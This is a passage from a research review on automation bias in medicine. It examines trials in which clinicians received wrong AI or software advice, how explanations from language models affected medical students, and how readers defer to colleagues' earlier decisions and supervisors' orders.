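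The novices also had good reason to trust the AI, because the researchers told them it was 90% accurate, although it was right only half the time. Jussupow and colleagues calculate that with a system that was 90% accurate, the novices would have been right about 87% of the time, better than they managed alone. They were still over-relying on the advice if they could read the contrary evidence on the screen, but the false claim probably made over-reliance more common.

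The novices did not rush, taking an average of 2 minutes 34 seconds with the AI and 2 minutes 21 seconds without it. The screens with advice also contained the extra measurements, so the times are not a fair comparison, and a few people could have stopped at once without it showing in the average. Thinking aloud may also have slowed the novices down or made them more careful. But it recorded their reasons before they had a decision to defend, whereas the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had not been there gave their accounts afterwards.

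### Explanations as reasons to agree

Many designers of AI systems hope that explanations will help people spot bad advice, but explanations might also make this harder by giving people reasons to agree and saving them the effort of looking for other reasons. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right prescription. They then saw a recommendation from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw the model's reasoning.

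The model was right for 73% of the questions in the test bank. When it was right, explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%. The effect depended heavily on what the student had thought at first:

| Student's first choice | Model's advice | Probability given to the correct drug, without explanation | With explanation |
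|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The explanations mattered far more when the model disagreed with the student than when it agreed. Students who were right at first and then got wrong advice lost 14 points because of the explanations, while those who were wrong at first and then got correct advice gained 14. This looks more like persuasion than confirmation of a prior belief, because explanations that worked mainly by confirming beliefs should have mattered most when the model agreed. However, students who agreed with a correct answer were already nearly certain, so an explanation had little room to make them surer.

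Confirmation bias could still occur later, once a student takes the model's answer seriously. An explanation draws attention to the findings that fit the answer, much as considering an anchor does in Strack and Mussweiler's theory. A student who considered only those findings would be testing the answer in a biased way. The experiment did not record which facts students considered, so it cannot distinguish this bias from simple trust in a fluent argument. Researchers could test for the bias by giving some students an explanation that also lists the findings against the recommended drug.

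Explanations increased the harm, but much of it occurred without them. Students who had chosen the right drug gave it an average probability of only 36% after seeing a wrong recommendation with no explanation.

Khanna and colleagues estimate over-reliance by calculating how accurate a student who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would have to think the model was to change their answers as much as the students did. When the model was right, students changed their answers as if it were 88% accurate with explanations and 84% without. When it was wrong, the figures were 79% and 76%. All four exceed the model's true accuracy of 73%. But the calculation assumes that explanations contain no evidence of their own. A student who reads that a patient's blood fats are dangerously high, and remembers which drug treats that, has good reason to become surer than the model's track record alone would justify.

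The explanations did not help students tell good advice from bad, which is a better sign of trouble. They increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and they made students more certain even when the model was wrong. The explanations still raised the average probability students gave to the correct drug by 3.3 points, because the model was usually right. Students had been right 62% of the time in an earlier round without help, so following the model more closely would have improved their results even if they had ignored its reasons.

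Khanna and colleagues also report that showing probabilities made the problem worse. When the model was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if it gave its top two choices with a probability for each, and by 3.1 points if it named a single drug, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, students who saw probabilities still gave the correct drug a higher average probability than those who saw one name (11.6% compared with 7.3%). The model's second choice may sometimes have been correct, which would have given those students a useful hint.

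More experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Among laypeople, explanations from a language model produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest loss when it was wrong, about 21%. Primary care physicians' accuracy stayed about the same even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

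Xu proposes that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas for others the explanation may become part of the evidence. This fits the finding that knowledge protected the Dutch residents better than extra time did. But experience also brings confidence, and a doctor who dismisses most advice will resist bad explanations without evaluating them. Ruling this out would require checking whether the experienced doctors still accepted good advice that contradicted their first opinion.

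Physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and most when it came with an explanation. Average performance across both orders could therefore look steady even if physicians who saw the recommendation first did worse.

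## Trials in which clinicians received wrong machine advice

A trial can measure how much wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy without showing which bias is responsible. Estimates of the drop range from about 4 to 60 percentage points, and much of that spread seems to come from how researchers designed the trials and counted errors.

### Flawed suggestions from a language model

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's suggestions. Half the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted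 serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

Physicians with unaltered suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some flawed ones. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with unaltered suggestions put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These intervals are about as narrow as they would be if every answer had come from a different physician. But each physician gave six answers, and one who trusts the model on one case will probably trust it on the next, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

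The averages also understate the effect of a flawed suggestion, because they include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the flawed cases, a loss of 29 percentage points before adjustment or 37 after. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model. The loss was therefore probably larger among those who read a flawed suggestion.

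Every physician in the trial had access to advice, so the 23-point gap between good and bad advice combines the benefit of one with the harm of the other. If the physicians would have scored 75% for their reasoning without advice, the unaltered suggestions would have raised their scores by 10 points. The flawed suggestions would have lowered them by 13 points, to about 62% on the same assumption as before. The trial also doesn't show whether the course on language models helped, because there was no untrained group.

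### Ten good suggestions, then twelve bad ones

An earlier experiment found a much larger gap. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

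| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system got the first ten cases right, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. Someone who started with no idea how reliable it was could then reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time, by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It was right in only 70% of the next 40 cases, so the radiologists, like Jussupow and colleagues' novices, had reason to expect a more accurate system than the one they got.

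Trust of this kind can also persist after errors, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong category and doesn't learn the right one will count the case as another success for the system. But it isn't clear how much the opening run mattered, because every radiologist saw it. Beck and colleagues did vary the first few suggestions in their emissions task, and it made no meaningful difference.

Dratsch and colleagues also had no group that read the mammograms without the system, a limitation they acknowledged, according to the radiology news site Diagnostic Imaging. So the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists, like Qazi and colleagues' 14-point gap, only compares performance with good and bad advice. We don't know where unaided radiologists would fall between the two.

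Radiologists at all three experience levels did almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct. The inexperienced radiologists would probably have done worse than the experts without the system. If so, they gained more from correct advice as well as losing more from wrong advice. Relying heavily on the system may have been sensible for them, even though it greatly reduced their accuracy when the system was wrong.

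The experts lost less accuracy, but the drop was still large. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), yet only 45.5% of their ratings were correct when the system was wrong. That figure is a rough estimate because there were only five experts.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it was higher than the true category. In these cases, their average score on the study's measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for experts. Higher categories generally mean that cancer is more strongly suspected, so in practice much of the difference between novices and experts would consist of unnecessary tests. Novices may find it harder to dismiss a warning than a reassurance,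 much as Skitka's students tended to side with whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor.

### Clinicians who judge the case first

Wrong advice did less harm in two trials that asked clinicians for their own judgment before showing them the machine's advice. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, most of them in the UK and Ireland. Each judged three X-ray examinations of the hand, arm or shoulder region, drawn at random from a set of 21. For each image, participants said whether they saw an abnormality, looked at a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and answered again. They then saw the AI's result for the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage. The AI was real and had done well on its developers' test images, but it got only 12 of these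 21 examinations right.

When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points, from 49.2% to 62.6%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points, from 62.3% to 57.5%. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. The change in accuracy was statistically significant only when the AI was right, which is unsurprising because it was wrong on just nine examinations.

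These figures probably exaggerate the benefit and understate the harm. The "before" figures come from judgments of single images, and the "after" figures from judgments of the whole examination. A fracture may be visible from one angle and not from another, so participants could have improved just by seeing the full set. Rainey and colleagues asked them to judge the full set before they saw the AI's advice, which would have given a much fairer baseline, but left those answers out of the analysis.

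Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the AI's verdict, 32.7% of the time compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. The students were less accurate to begin with, so this does not necessarily mean that they trusted the AI too much.

Participants' trust in the AI fell as they used it, in a trial that did not begin with a run of AI successes. On a scale from 0 to 5, students' average trust dropped from 4.1 to 3.4 and radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2. The participants who answered the final question had seen only three examinations each, so some of them evidently noticed quickly that the AI was poor.

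Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, came closer to real working conditions by putting 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis. They then saw an AI recommendation, could revise their doses, and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically. For two of the six patients, the researchers had made the recommendation unsafe by setting the dose of one or both treatments far too high or too low.

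The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues report in their summary that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes those who did not stop it but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, the physicians did not stop about 13, and for about 6 of those they did not ask for help either.

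Experience made little difference to how often physicians stopped unsafe advice (79% for those with less than five years in intensive care and 83% for the rest). But junior physicians wanted a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior ones, so juniors stopped or escalated slightly more of the unsafe recommendations. A junior doctor on a night shift with no senior colleague nearby may be less safe than these figures suggest.

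Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which measures how far physicians moved their doses towards the machine's recommendation, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. Some physicians who would have stopped an unsafe recommendation may therefore still have moved their own dose towards it. A trial that recorded only the decision to stop would not have detected this influence.

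### When the machine misses a cancer

In all of these trials the machine gave an answer, but computer-aided mammography can also mislead doctors by failing to mark anything. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data law, describes a study in which this happened. It attributes some of the cases doctors missed to reduced vigilance when the computer had failed to detect an abnormality. With ambiguous mammograms, doctors also took the absence of a mark as reassurance that the woman needed no further examination. The first mistake fits complacency, but in the second the doctor has looked at the image and treats the lack of a mark as evidence about it.

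A newer experiment measured how readers perform when the AI fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's breast-screening programme as they examined 60 sets of mammograms, once with AI prompts and once without. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in this experiment the median reader detected 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when reading alone, but 39% when reading with the AI. This is strong evidence that the AI caused omission errors, because the same readers could find many of these cancers without it.

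According to AuntMinnie's news report on the experiment, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer. This favours the explanation that they paid too little attention over the explanation that they studied the cancer and then dismissed it. But readers who took the lack of an AI warning to mean there was no cancer would also move on sooner, so the eye movements do not show whether the lack of attention or the belief came first. The researchers had also chosen a set of cases with an unusually large share of AI errors.

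### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the disagreement between studies arises only because they use different denominators. Suppose a clinician sees 100 cases and the machine gives wrong advice on 20. The clinician is right about 15 of those 20 at first, but abandons the correct answer in 6. That is 6% of all cases, 30% of the cases with wrong advice, and 40% of the wrong-advice cases that the clinician first got right.

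*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. The pathologists' rate of 7% is also a share of all judgments. Among Jussupow and colleagues' novices who started with the right diagnosis and then noticed wrong advice, at least one in three gave up their diagnosis. Clinicians could have been about equally deferential in all three studies despite the different rates, because the third rate leaves out novices who started with a wrong diagnosis or didn't notice wrong advice.

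Relative figures cause similar confusion. According to one summary, Goddard and colleagues' 2011 review produced a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. That would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%, or one of 50% to 63%. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists' error rate was about 20% with correct suggestions and 80% with wrong ones, an increase of roughly 300%. The two figures may not conflict, because the experiment's comparison was with correct advice, so the increase also includes the loss of that advice's benefit.

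The trials also differed in design:

| Trial | Share of advice that was wrong | Clinician gave own answer first | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | Not required | Right diagnosis first in about 62% of flawed cases (estimated) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 | No | 20% to 46% of ratings correct |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 | Yes | 57.5% of judgments correct |
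| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 | Yes | 83% of unsafe recommendations stopped |

Task difficulty probably explains a good deal of the difference between these trials' results. Festor and colleagues made their unsafe doses extreme so that most specialists would object to them. The radiologists reading mammograms had to name the exact BI-RADS category, and mammograms in adjacent categories can look much alike. Rainey and colleagues' participants only had to choose between normal and abnormal, so even someone guessing would get about half of the examinations right. Someone who always followed the AI's wrong suggestions would score zero in either task, but clinicians have more room to doubt their own reading, and so to defer to the AI, when several answers are plausible.

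The machine advice in the trials was wrong much more often than most hospitals would accept. This inflates the number of mistakes clinicians make but, as in the flight simulators, it may also make them more wary and so less likely to follow any one error. *Black Box Warning* cites a study outside the laboratory in which clinicians accepted wrong electrocardiogram readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, a lower rate than in the Swedish primary care study.

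Asking clinicians for their own answer first might also reduce the harm. The two trials that did so found less harm, and Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists rarely revised their first answer. But Dratsch and colleagues used a harder rating task and a system that participants had come to trust, so we can't attribute the whole difference to when clinicians gave their answer. Clinicians who have already answered may also keep a mistake that the machine would have corrected.

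### Setting the harm against the gain

The harm from over-reliance depends on how often the machine is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' figures imply that inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of ratings right with a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 77% with one that is wrong 5% of the time. A radiologist who would be right 70% of the time alone should avoid the first system and use the second, despite following nearly all of its errors. This assumes radiologists treat both systems alike, but they might check the better one less.

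In Rainey and colleagues' trial, the gain from correct advice was nearly three times the loss from wrong advice (13.4 points against 4.8), although the flawed baseline makes that ratio unreliable. Taken at face value, these figures imply that participants would benefit overall as long as the AI was right at least 27% of the time. That threshold seems far too low for an AI choosing between only two answers, since random guessing would be right about half the time, and this is another reason to doubt the baseline.

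Large trials in real clinics avoid much of this guesswork because they include good and bad advice in their natural proportions. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. If omission errors had cancelled out the benefit of AI support, the AI group should have had more of these cancers.

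Readers can miss cancers because of an AI and still find more cancers overall. The two results are compatible because Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cancers that their AI had missed, while MASAI's readers saw such cases only as often as they occurred. We can't tell from either result how many cancers MASAI's readers would have caught with the same AI if they had stayed as vigilant as they were without it.

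Clinicians can also rely on a machine too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently did not use much of what the model got right. If Qazi and colleagues' physicians made as little use of correct advice, most of the loss they suffered from flawed advice would be real harm rather than the missed benefit of correct advice. But they had trained with language models and worked on different cases, so they may have gained more from good suggestions.

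### Which bias was responsible

Any of the four diagnostic biases could have produced these results, and so could ordinary trust. All of Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw the suggestion while they rated the mammogram, so the experiment can't show whether it would have influenced them less if they had seen it after making their own rating, which is the test for anchoring. RSNA reports that the radiologists spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. They may have ended their search sooner as they came to trust the system, but people also get faster at repetitive tasks.

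According to the registration *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Qazi and colleagues required physicians to name three possible diagnoses, list findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps. The overall score combines these parts, but separate scores could help distinguish premature closure from confirmation bias. If flawed advice led to premature closure, physicians should have named fewer plausible alternatives. If it led to confirmation bias, they should have named the alternatives but overlooked the evidence against the model's top diagnosis. Separate scores would still need careful interpretation, because a physician who copied the model's text would lose points on every part without having reasoned about the case.

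Every physician had to write down evidence against each diagnosis, including the one the model had suggested, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. This also makes it harder to attribute the effect to a simple failure to think of objections. Listing arguments against an anchor reduced its influence in Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer's experiment. It may have done so here too, but there is no way to know without a group that skipped this step.

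Festor and colleagues came closest to observing physicians' reasoning. They recorded each physician's doses before and after the advice, and 19 of the 38 wore working eye-tracking glasses. The physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but paid no more attention to its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. This lack of extra checking looks a little like premature closure, but the physicians may not have needed a second look, because they had already examined the patient and settled on a dose, and most of them rejected the unsafe advice anyway. The 13 or so cases in which a physician did not reject unsafe advice would be more revealing, but with eye-tracking for only half of the group, there are too few of them to analyse.

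It is also unclear how much automation contributed to the errors. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some it came from an AI and others it came from a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups.

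## Evidence on deference to a colleague's or supervisor's earlier action

The human expert in Gaube and colleagues' experiment had no power over the physicians who received the advice, but in a hospital, the person who acted first may be the physician's supervisor.

In the sepsis example, a doctor comes on shift and finds that a supervisor has already started antibiotics. The doctor might continue them because the supervisor presumably saw signs of sepsis (information), because the decision is the supervisor's to make (authority), or because stopping them would cause an argument (conflict avoidance).

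These reasons often occur together, but they predict different behaviour. If the doctor treats the supervisor's action as information, the doctor should think sepsis more likely after seeing it, and should give it less weight if the supervisor is often wrong or only followed the alarm. If the doctor defers to authority, the supervisor's decision should carry weight even when the supervisor knows no more about the question than the doctor does. If the doctor fears an argument, the doctor should change the decision but not their private opinion, as with fear of blame.

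Diagnosis momentum requires growing certainty, so it depends mainly on information, or on people treating rank as information. Authority and the social consequences of disagreeing can keep a wrong diagnosis in place even if nobody believes it.

### A nurse's note about heart failure

Triage notes are a good place to look for the effect of information apart from social pressure, because a triage nurse has little authority over a doctor and is unlikely to be offended if the doctor considers another diagnosis. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath, using records from 104 US veterans' facilities between 2011 and 2018. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal.

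Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit. In 4.1% of cases the note mentioned heart failure, and in the rest it did not. These are the results, adjusted for differences in the patients' age, medical history and other characteristics:

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to those tests | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
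| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The analysis compared visits to the same physician, so a few doctors who rarely test for clots can't explain the difference.

Ly and colleagues interpret the results as anchoring. However, the doctors ordered more tests that could support heart failure and fewer that could reveal an alternative, which is what a positive test strategy would produce. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) describes anchoring as acting mainly on how people weigh information, not on what they look for. By that standard, the change in testing is closer to confirmation bias. No group of doctors saw the note last, so the records can't show whether its position mattered.

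Another possibility is that the doctors learned something useful from the note. Ly and colleagues argue against this because the two groups had similar rates of embolism within 30 days. But their estimate is compatible with a risk about a fifth lower among patients whose note mentioned heart failure. A difference that large would justify some of the drop in testing, but probably not all of it, because testing fell by about a third.

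The groups differed in other ways. According to JournalFeed, which summarises medical research, 43.6% of patients whose note mentioned heart failure had previous admissions for worsening heart failure, compared with 25.5% of the others. Ly and colleagues adjusted for this, but the nurse may have noticed signs missing from the data, such as swollen legs. JournalFeed also notes that some of the tests counted as checks for an embolism have other uses.

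The patients may also have influenced the doctors directly. A patient who tells the nurse that their heart failure is getting worse will probably tell the doctor the same, and the doctor could respond to that without reading the note. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The effect on diagnosis is less certain than the effect on testing. Only about 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism during about two of those visits, compared with about 11 expected at the other group's rate. Doctors found most of the embolisms in both groups only after the emergency visit, and Ly and colleagues think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

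### When a printed reading becomes a diagnosis

Readers can recognise a nurse's note as a nurse's, but once a doctor has copied a machine's reading into a patient's record, they can treat it as the doctor's own judgement even if nobody has checked it.

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-examined 2,298 electrocardiograms that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation, in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*. The software was wrong about 442 of them, which came from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the electrocardiogram did not correct the mistake. Physicians ordered unnecessary tests for 90 patients and started inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners and heart rhythm drugs, for 39. In 43 cases, the wrong reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal (intermittent) atrial fibrillation.

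The word "paroxysmal" may make a wrong diagnosis more likely to persist. A normal tracing at the next visit would count against constant atrial fibrillation, but people with the paroxysmal form, which comes and goes, often have normal tracings. So a doctor who sees a normal rhythm a year later has little reason to question the diagnosis unless they recheck the original tracing.

Diagnosis momentum could begin this way, but Bogun and colleagues' figures don't establish that anyone became more certain as the label was passed along. If all 43 patients with the false final diagnosis were among the 92 whose readings went uncorrected, slightly more than half of those 92 did not receive that final diagnosis. The further tests may have helped some of them avoid it.

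*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the Swedish study described at the start of this report, notes that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient. Of the 12 patients who wrongly started blood thinners, five later received a correct reading, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional service that oversees such treatment. The other seven had no recorded correction.

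A second person can also stop a mistake. The Swedish primary care physicians asked a cardiologist about nine of the misread tracings, and the diagnosis was corrected in all nine. These consultations differed from the handovers that produce momentum, because a physician who asks for help probably already has some doubt and so presents a question instead of a settled diagnosis.

The Swedish researchers found the physician's own interpretation in the records for 77 of the 89 misread tracings. The physician had accepted the mistake in 36 of those 77 (47%). In two hospital studies, including Bogun and colleagues', the equivalent figures were 24% and 15%. Primary care physicians may defer more, or they may be worse at reading tracings.

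A randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which the Swedish paper describes, suggests that the difficulty of the tracings matters a good deal. When the software was wrong, internal medicine residents read 48% of tracings correctly if they saw its reading and 57% if they did not. Seeing the wrong reading did some harm, but residents would have misread 43% of these tracings without it. When the software was right, seeing its reading raised their accuracy from 53% to 68%.

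*Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) tested 196 physicians and found that the odds of misreading atrial fibrillation were about 32 times as high when the automated interpretation was wrong. This is probably partly because some tracings confuse both software and people. Physicians with more clinical experience made about as many errors as the rest, but those who often saw smartwatch tracings made fewer.

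None of these studies can show whether physicians accept an earlier diagnosis as information or defer to the authority of its source. The software has no rank, so the first physician probably accepts its reading as information or doesn't check it. A later physician may accept the diagnosis out of respect for the colleague who recorded it, but patient records don't show whether the later physician knew where the label came from. Researchers could test the effect of authority by giving doctors the same tracing and label, then telling some that the label came from software and others that a cardiologist had confirmed it.

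### Whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision

Breast screening allows a more direct test of whether a colleague's decision changes someone's judgment. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second (blinding), and others show it. If the readers disagree, a third reader or a group makes the final decision.

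*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, using data on 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. When the first reader recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who could see the decision. If the centres were otherwise alike, seeing the decision removed about one in seven of these disagreements. Radiologists call it alliterative error when one reader repeats another's mistake, but some of the second readers who were swayed by the first decision will have been right to agree with it.

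When the first reader did not recall a woman, seeing that decision made no difference to the second reader's recall rate. Among women on their first screening visit, the rate was about 2.3% whether or not second readers were blinded.

That asymmetry is difficult to explain if readers were simply using the first reader's decision as information. Based on Cooper and colleagues' figures for the blinded group, about 1.1% of all the women had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within three years, compared with about 16% of those the first reader recalled and 0.3% of those the first reader passed. Both decisions were informative, so second readers should have become more willing to recall a woman if the first reader had recalled her and less willing if the first reader had passed her.

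Fear of blame could explain the difference, because missing a cancer that a colleague had spotted would be especially hard to defend. A recall might also prompt the second reader to look again, whereas a pass would not. Or second readers might ignore a pass because they think their job is to find what the first reader missed.

In the Netherlands, seeing the first reader's decision seems to have had the opposite effect. A screening programme there alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading, and recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. The table gives the results from England and the Dutch figures that Cooper and colleagues report.

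| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| England: women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| England: cancers found, as a share of all cancers | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Netherlands: women recalled | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Netherlands: cancers found, as a share of all cancers | 83.1% | 75.5% |

In the Dutch system, one reader's decision to recall was enough, so a second reader's agreement with it changed nothing. The lower recall rate with unblinded reading therefore suggests that second readers sometimes dropped their suspicions when they saw that a colleague had passed the mammogram. The programme appears to have missed some cancers as a result, while in England the main harm was extra false alarms.

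The rules for settling disagreements may partly explain this contrast. An English reader who disagrees with a colleague refers the question to someone else, but a Dutch reader who disagreed overruled the colleague. If people find it easier to disagree when someone else makes the final decision, social discomfort was part of the reason. But the two programmes differed in other ways, and neither study recorded what the readers were thinking.

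Another weakness of the English comparison is that first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was going to be blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to see. The gap among second readers was 0.45 percentage points, so differences between centres could explain more than half of it. First readers might also be more cautious when they know a colleague will see their decision. The result was similar in six centres that used both arrangements, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole effect.

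In another Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 screening examinations. Blinded second readers found another 82, but this meant recalling 612 more women. If second readers only copied first readers, a screening programme could miss such additional cancers.

### Deferring to more experienced colleagues

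Any influence a colleague's decision has may depend on who made it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland. The second reader began without seeing the first reader's decision but could choose to look at it, along with the first reader's name.

Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The correlation between agreement and the experience gap (the second reader's experience minus the first reader's) was −0.40.

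Shared skill would not produce this pattern, because two people who judge mammograms independently should agree equally often whichever of them goes first. But four of the ten readers de Vries and colleagues could test had significantly different levels of agreement with the same partners depending on who read first. The correlation is less certain than it looks, because the 81 pairs came from only 11 people and so were not independent.

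Second readers may defer to an experienced colleague because of the colleague's authority or because experienced readers are probably more accurate. A novice with no other information would be sensible to give the experienced reader's opinion extra weight. To separate the two explanations, researchers could study senior readers with poor track records. If second readers know the track records and still defer to these seniors as much as to accurate ones, they are deferring to rank.

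de Vries and colleagues found no association between agreement and the rate of cancer detection, but some pairs read too few mammograms to give reliable rates. They also had no record of which second readers had looked at the earlier decision.

### Orders that trainees had reason to refuse

In mammography, a colleague's opinion usually provides some useful information. Researchers can remove most of that information in a simulation by having a supervisor order something the trainee already knows is wrong.

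Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, put anaesthesia trainees in a simulated emergency. A supervisor told them to give blood to a patient who had explicitly refused all transfusions for religious reasons. Most trainees obeyed. Most also failed to question the order, even when the experimenters had set up the team to be less hierarchical.

A supervisor's order is not evidence of whether the patient has refused blood, so trainees are unlikely to have obeyed because they took it as information about the refusal. A few might have assumed that the supervisor knew of some legal exception. For the rest, the obvious possibilities are that they accepted the supervisor's authority to decide, or that they disagreed and were afraid to say so. Trainees in either group would have behaved in much the same way.

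The less hierarchical team was meant to reduce the pressure, but a friendlier atmosphere doesn't change who will write the trainee's assessment. The emergency also left little time to argue, and some trainees may have believed that saving a life justified overriding the refusal. Asking each trainee privately, straight afterwards, what they would have done alone could help to identify those who did.

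People may obey more readily in a simulation, where no real patient can come to harm. *Facing hierarchy*, a study of residents in a simulated obstetric case, cites work by Calhoun and colleagues in which realistic simulations recreated clinical hierarchy and led to similar errors of judgment. That work supports using such simulations to study obedience, but the share of trainees who obey may still differ between a simulation and an operating theatre.

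Training results give some evidence that people defer partly because objecting is socially difficult. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that anaesthesia residents performed better in a simulated emergency after learning specific ways to challenge a supervisor than after general training in teamwork. If residents stayed silent only because they believed the supervisor, learning how to phrase an objection should not have helped much. The residents may also have learned from the training that they were allowed to object, which would reduce the supervisor's authority as well as the awkwardness of speaking.

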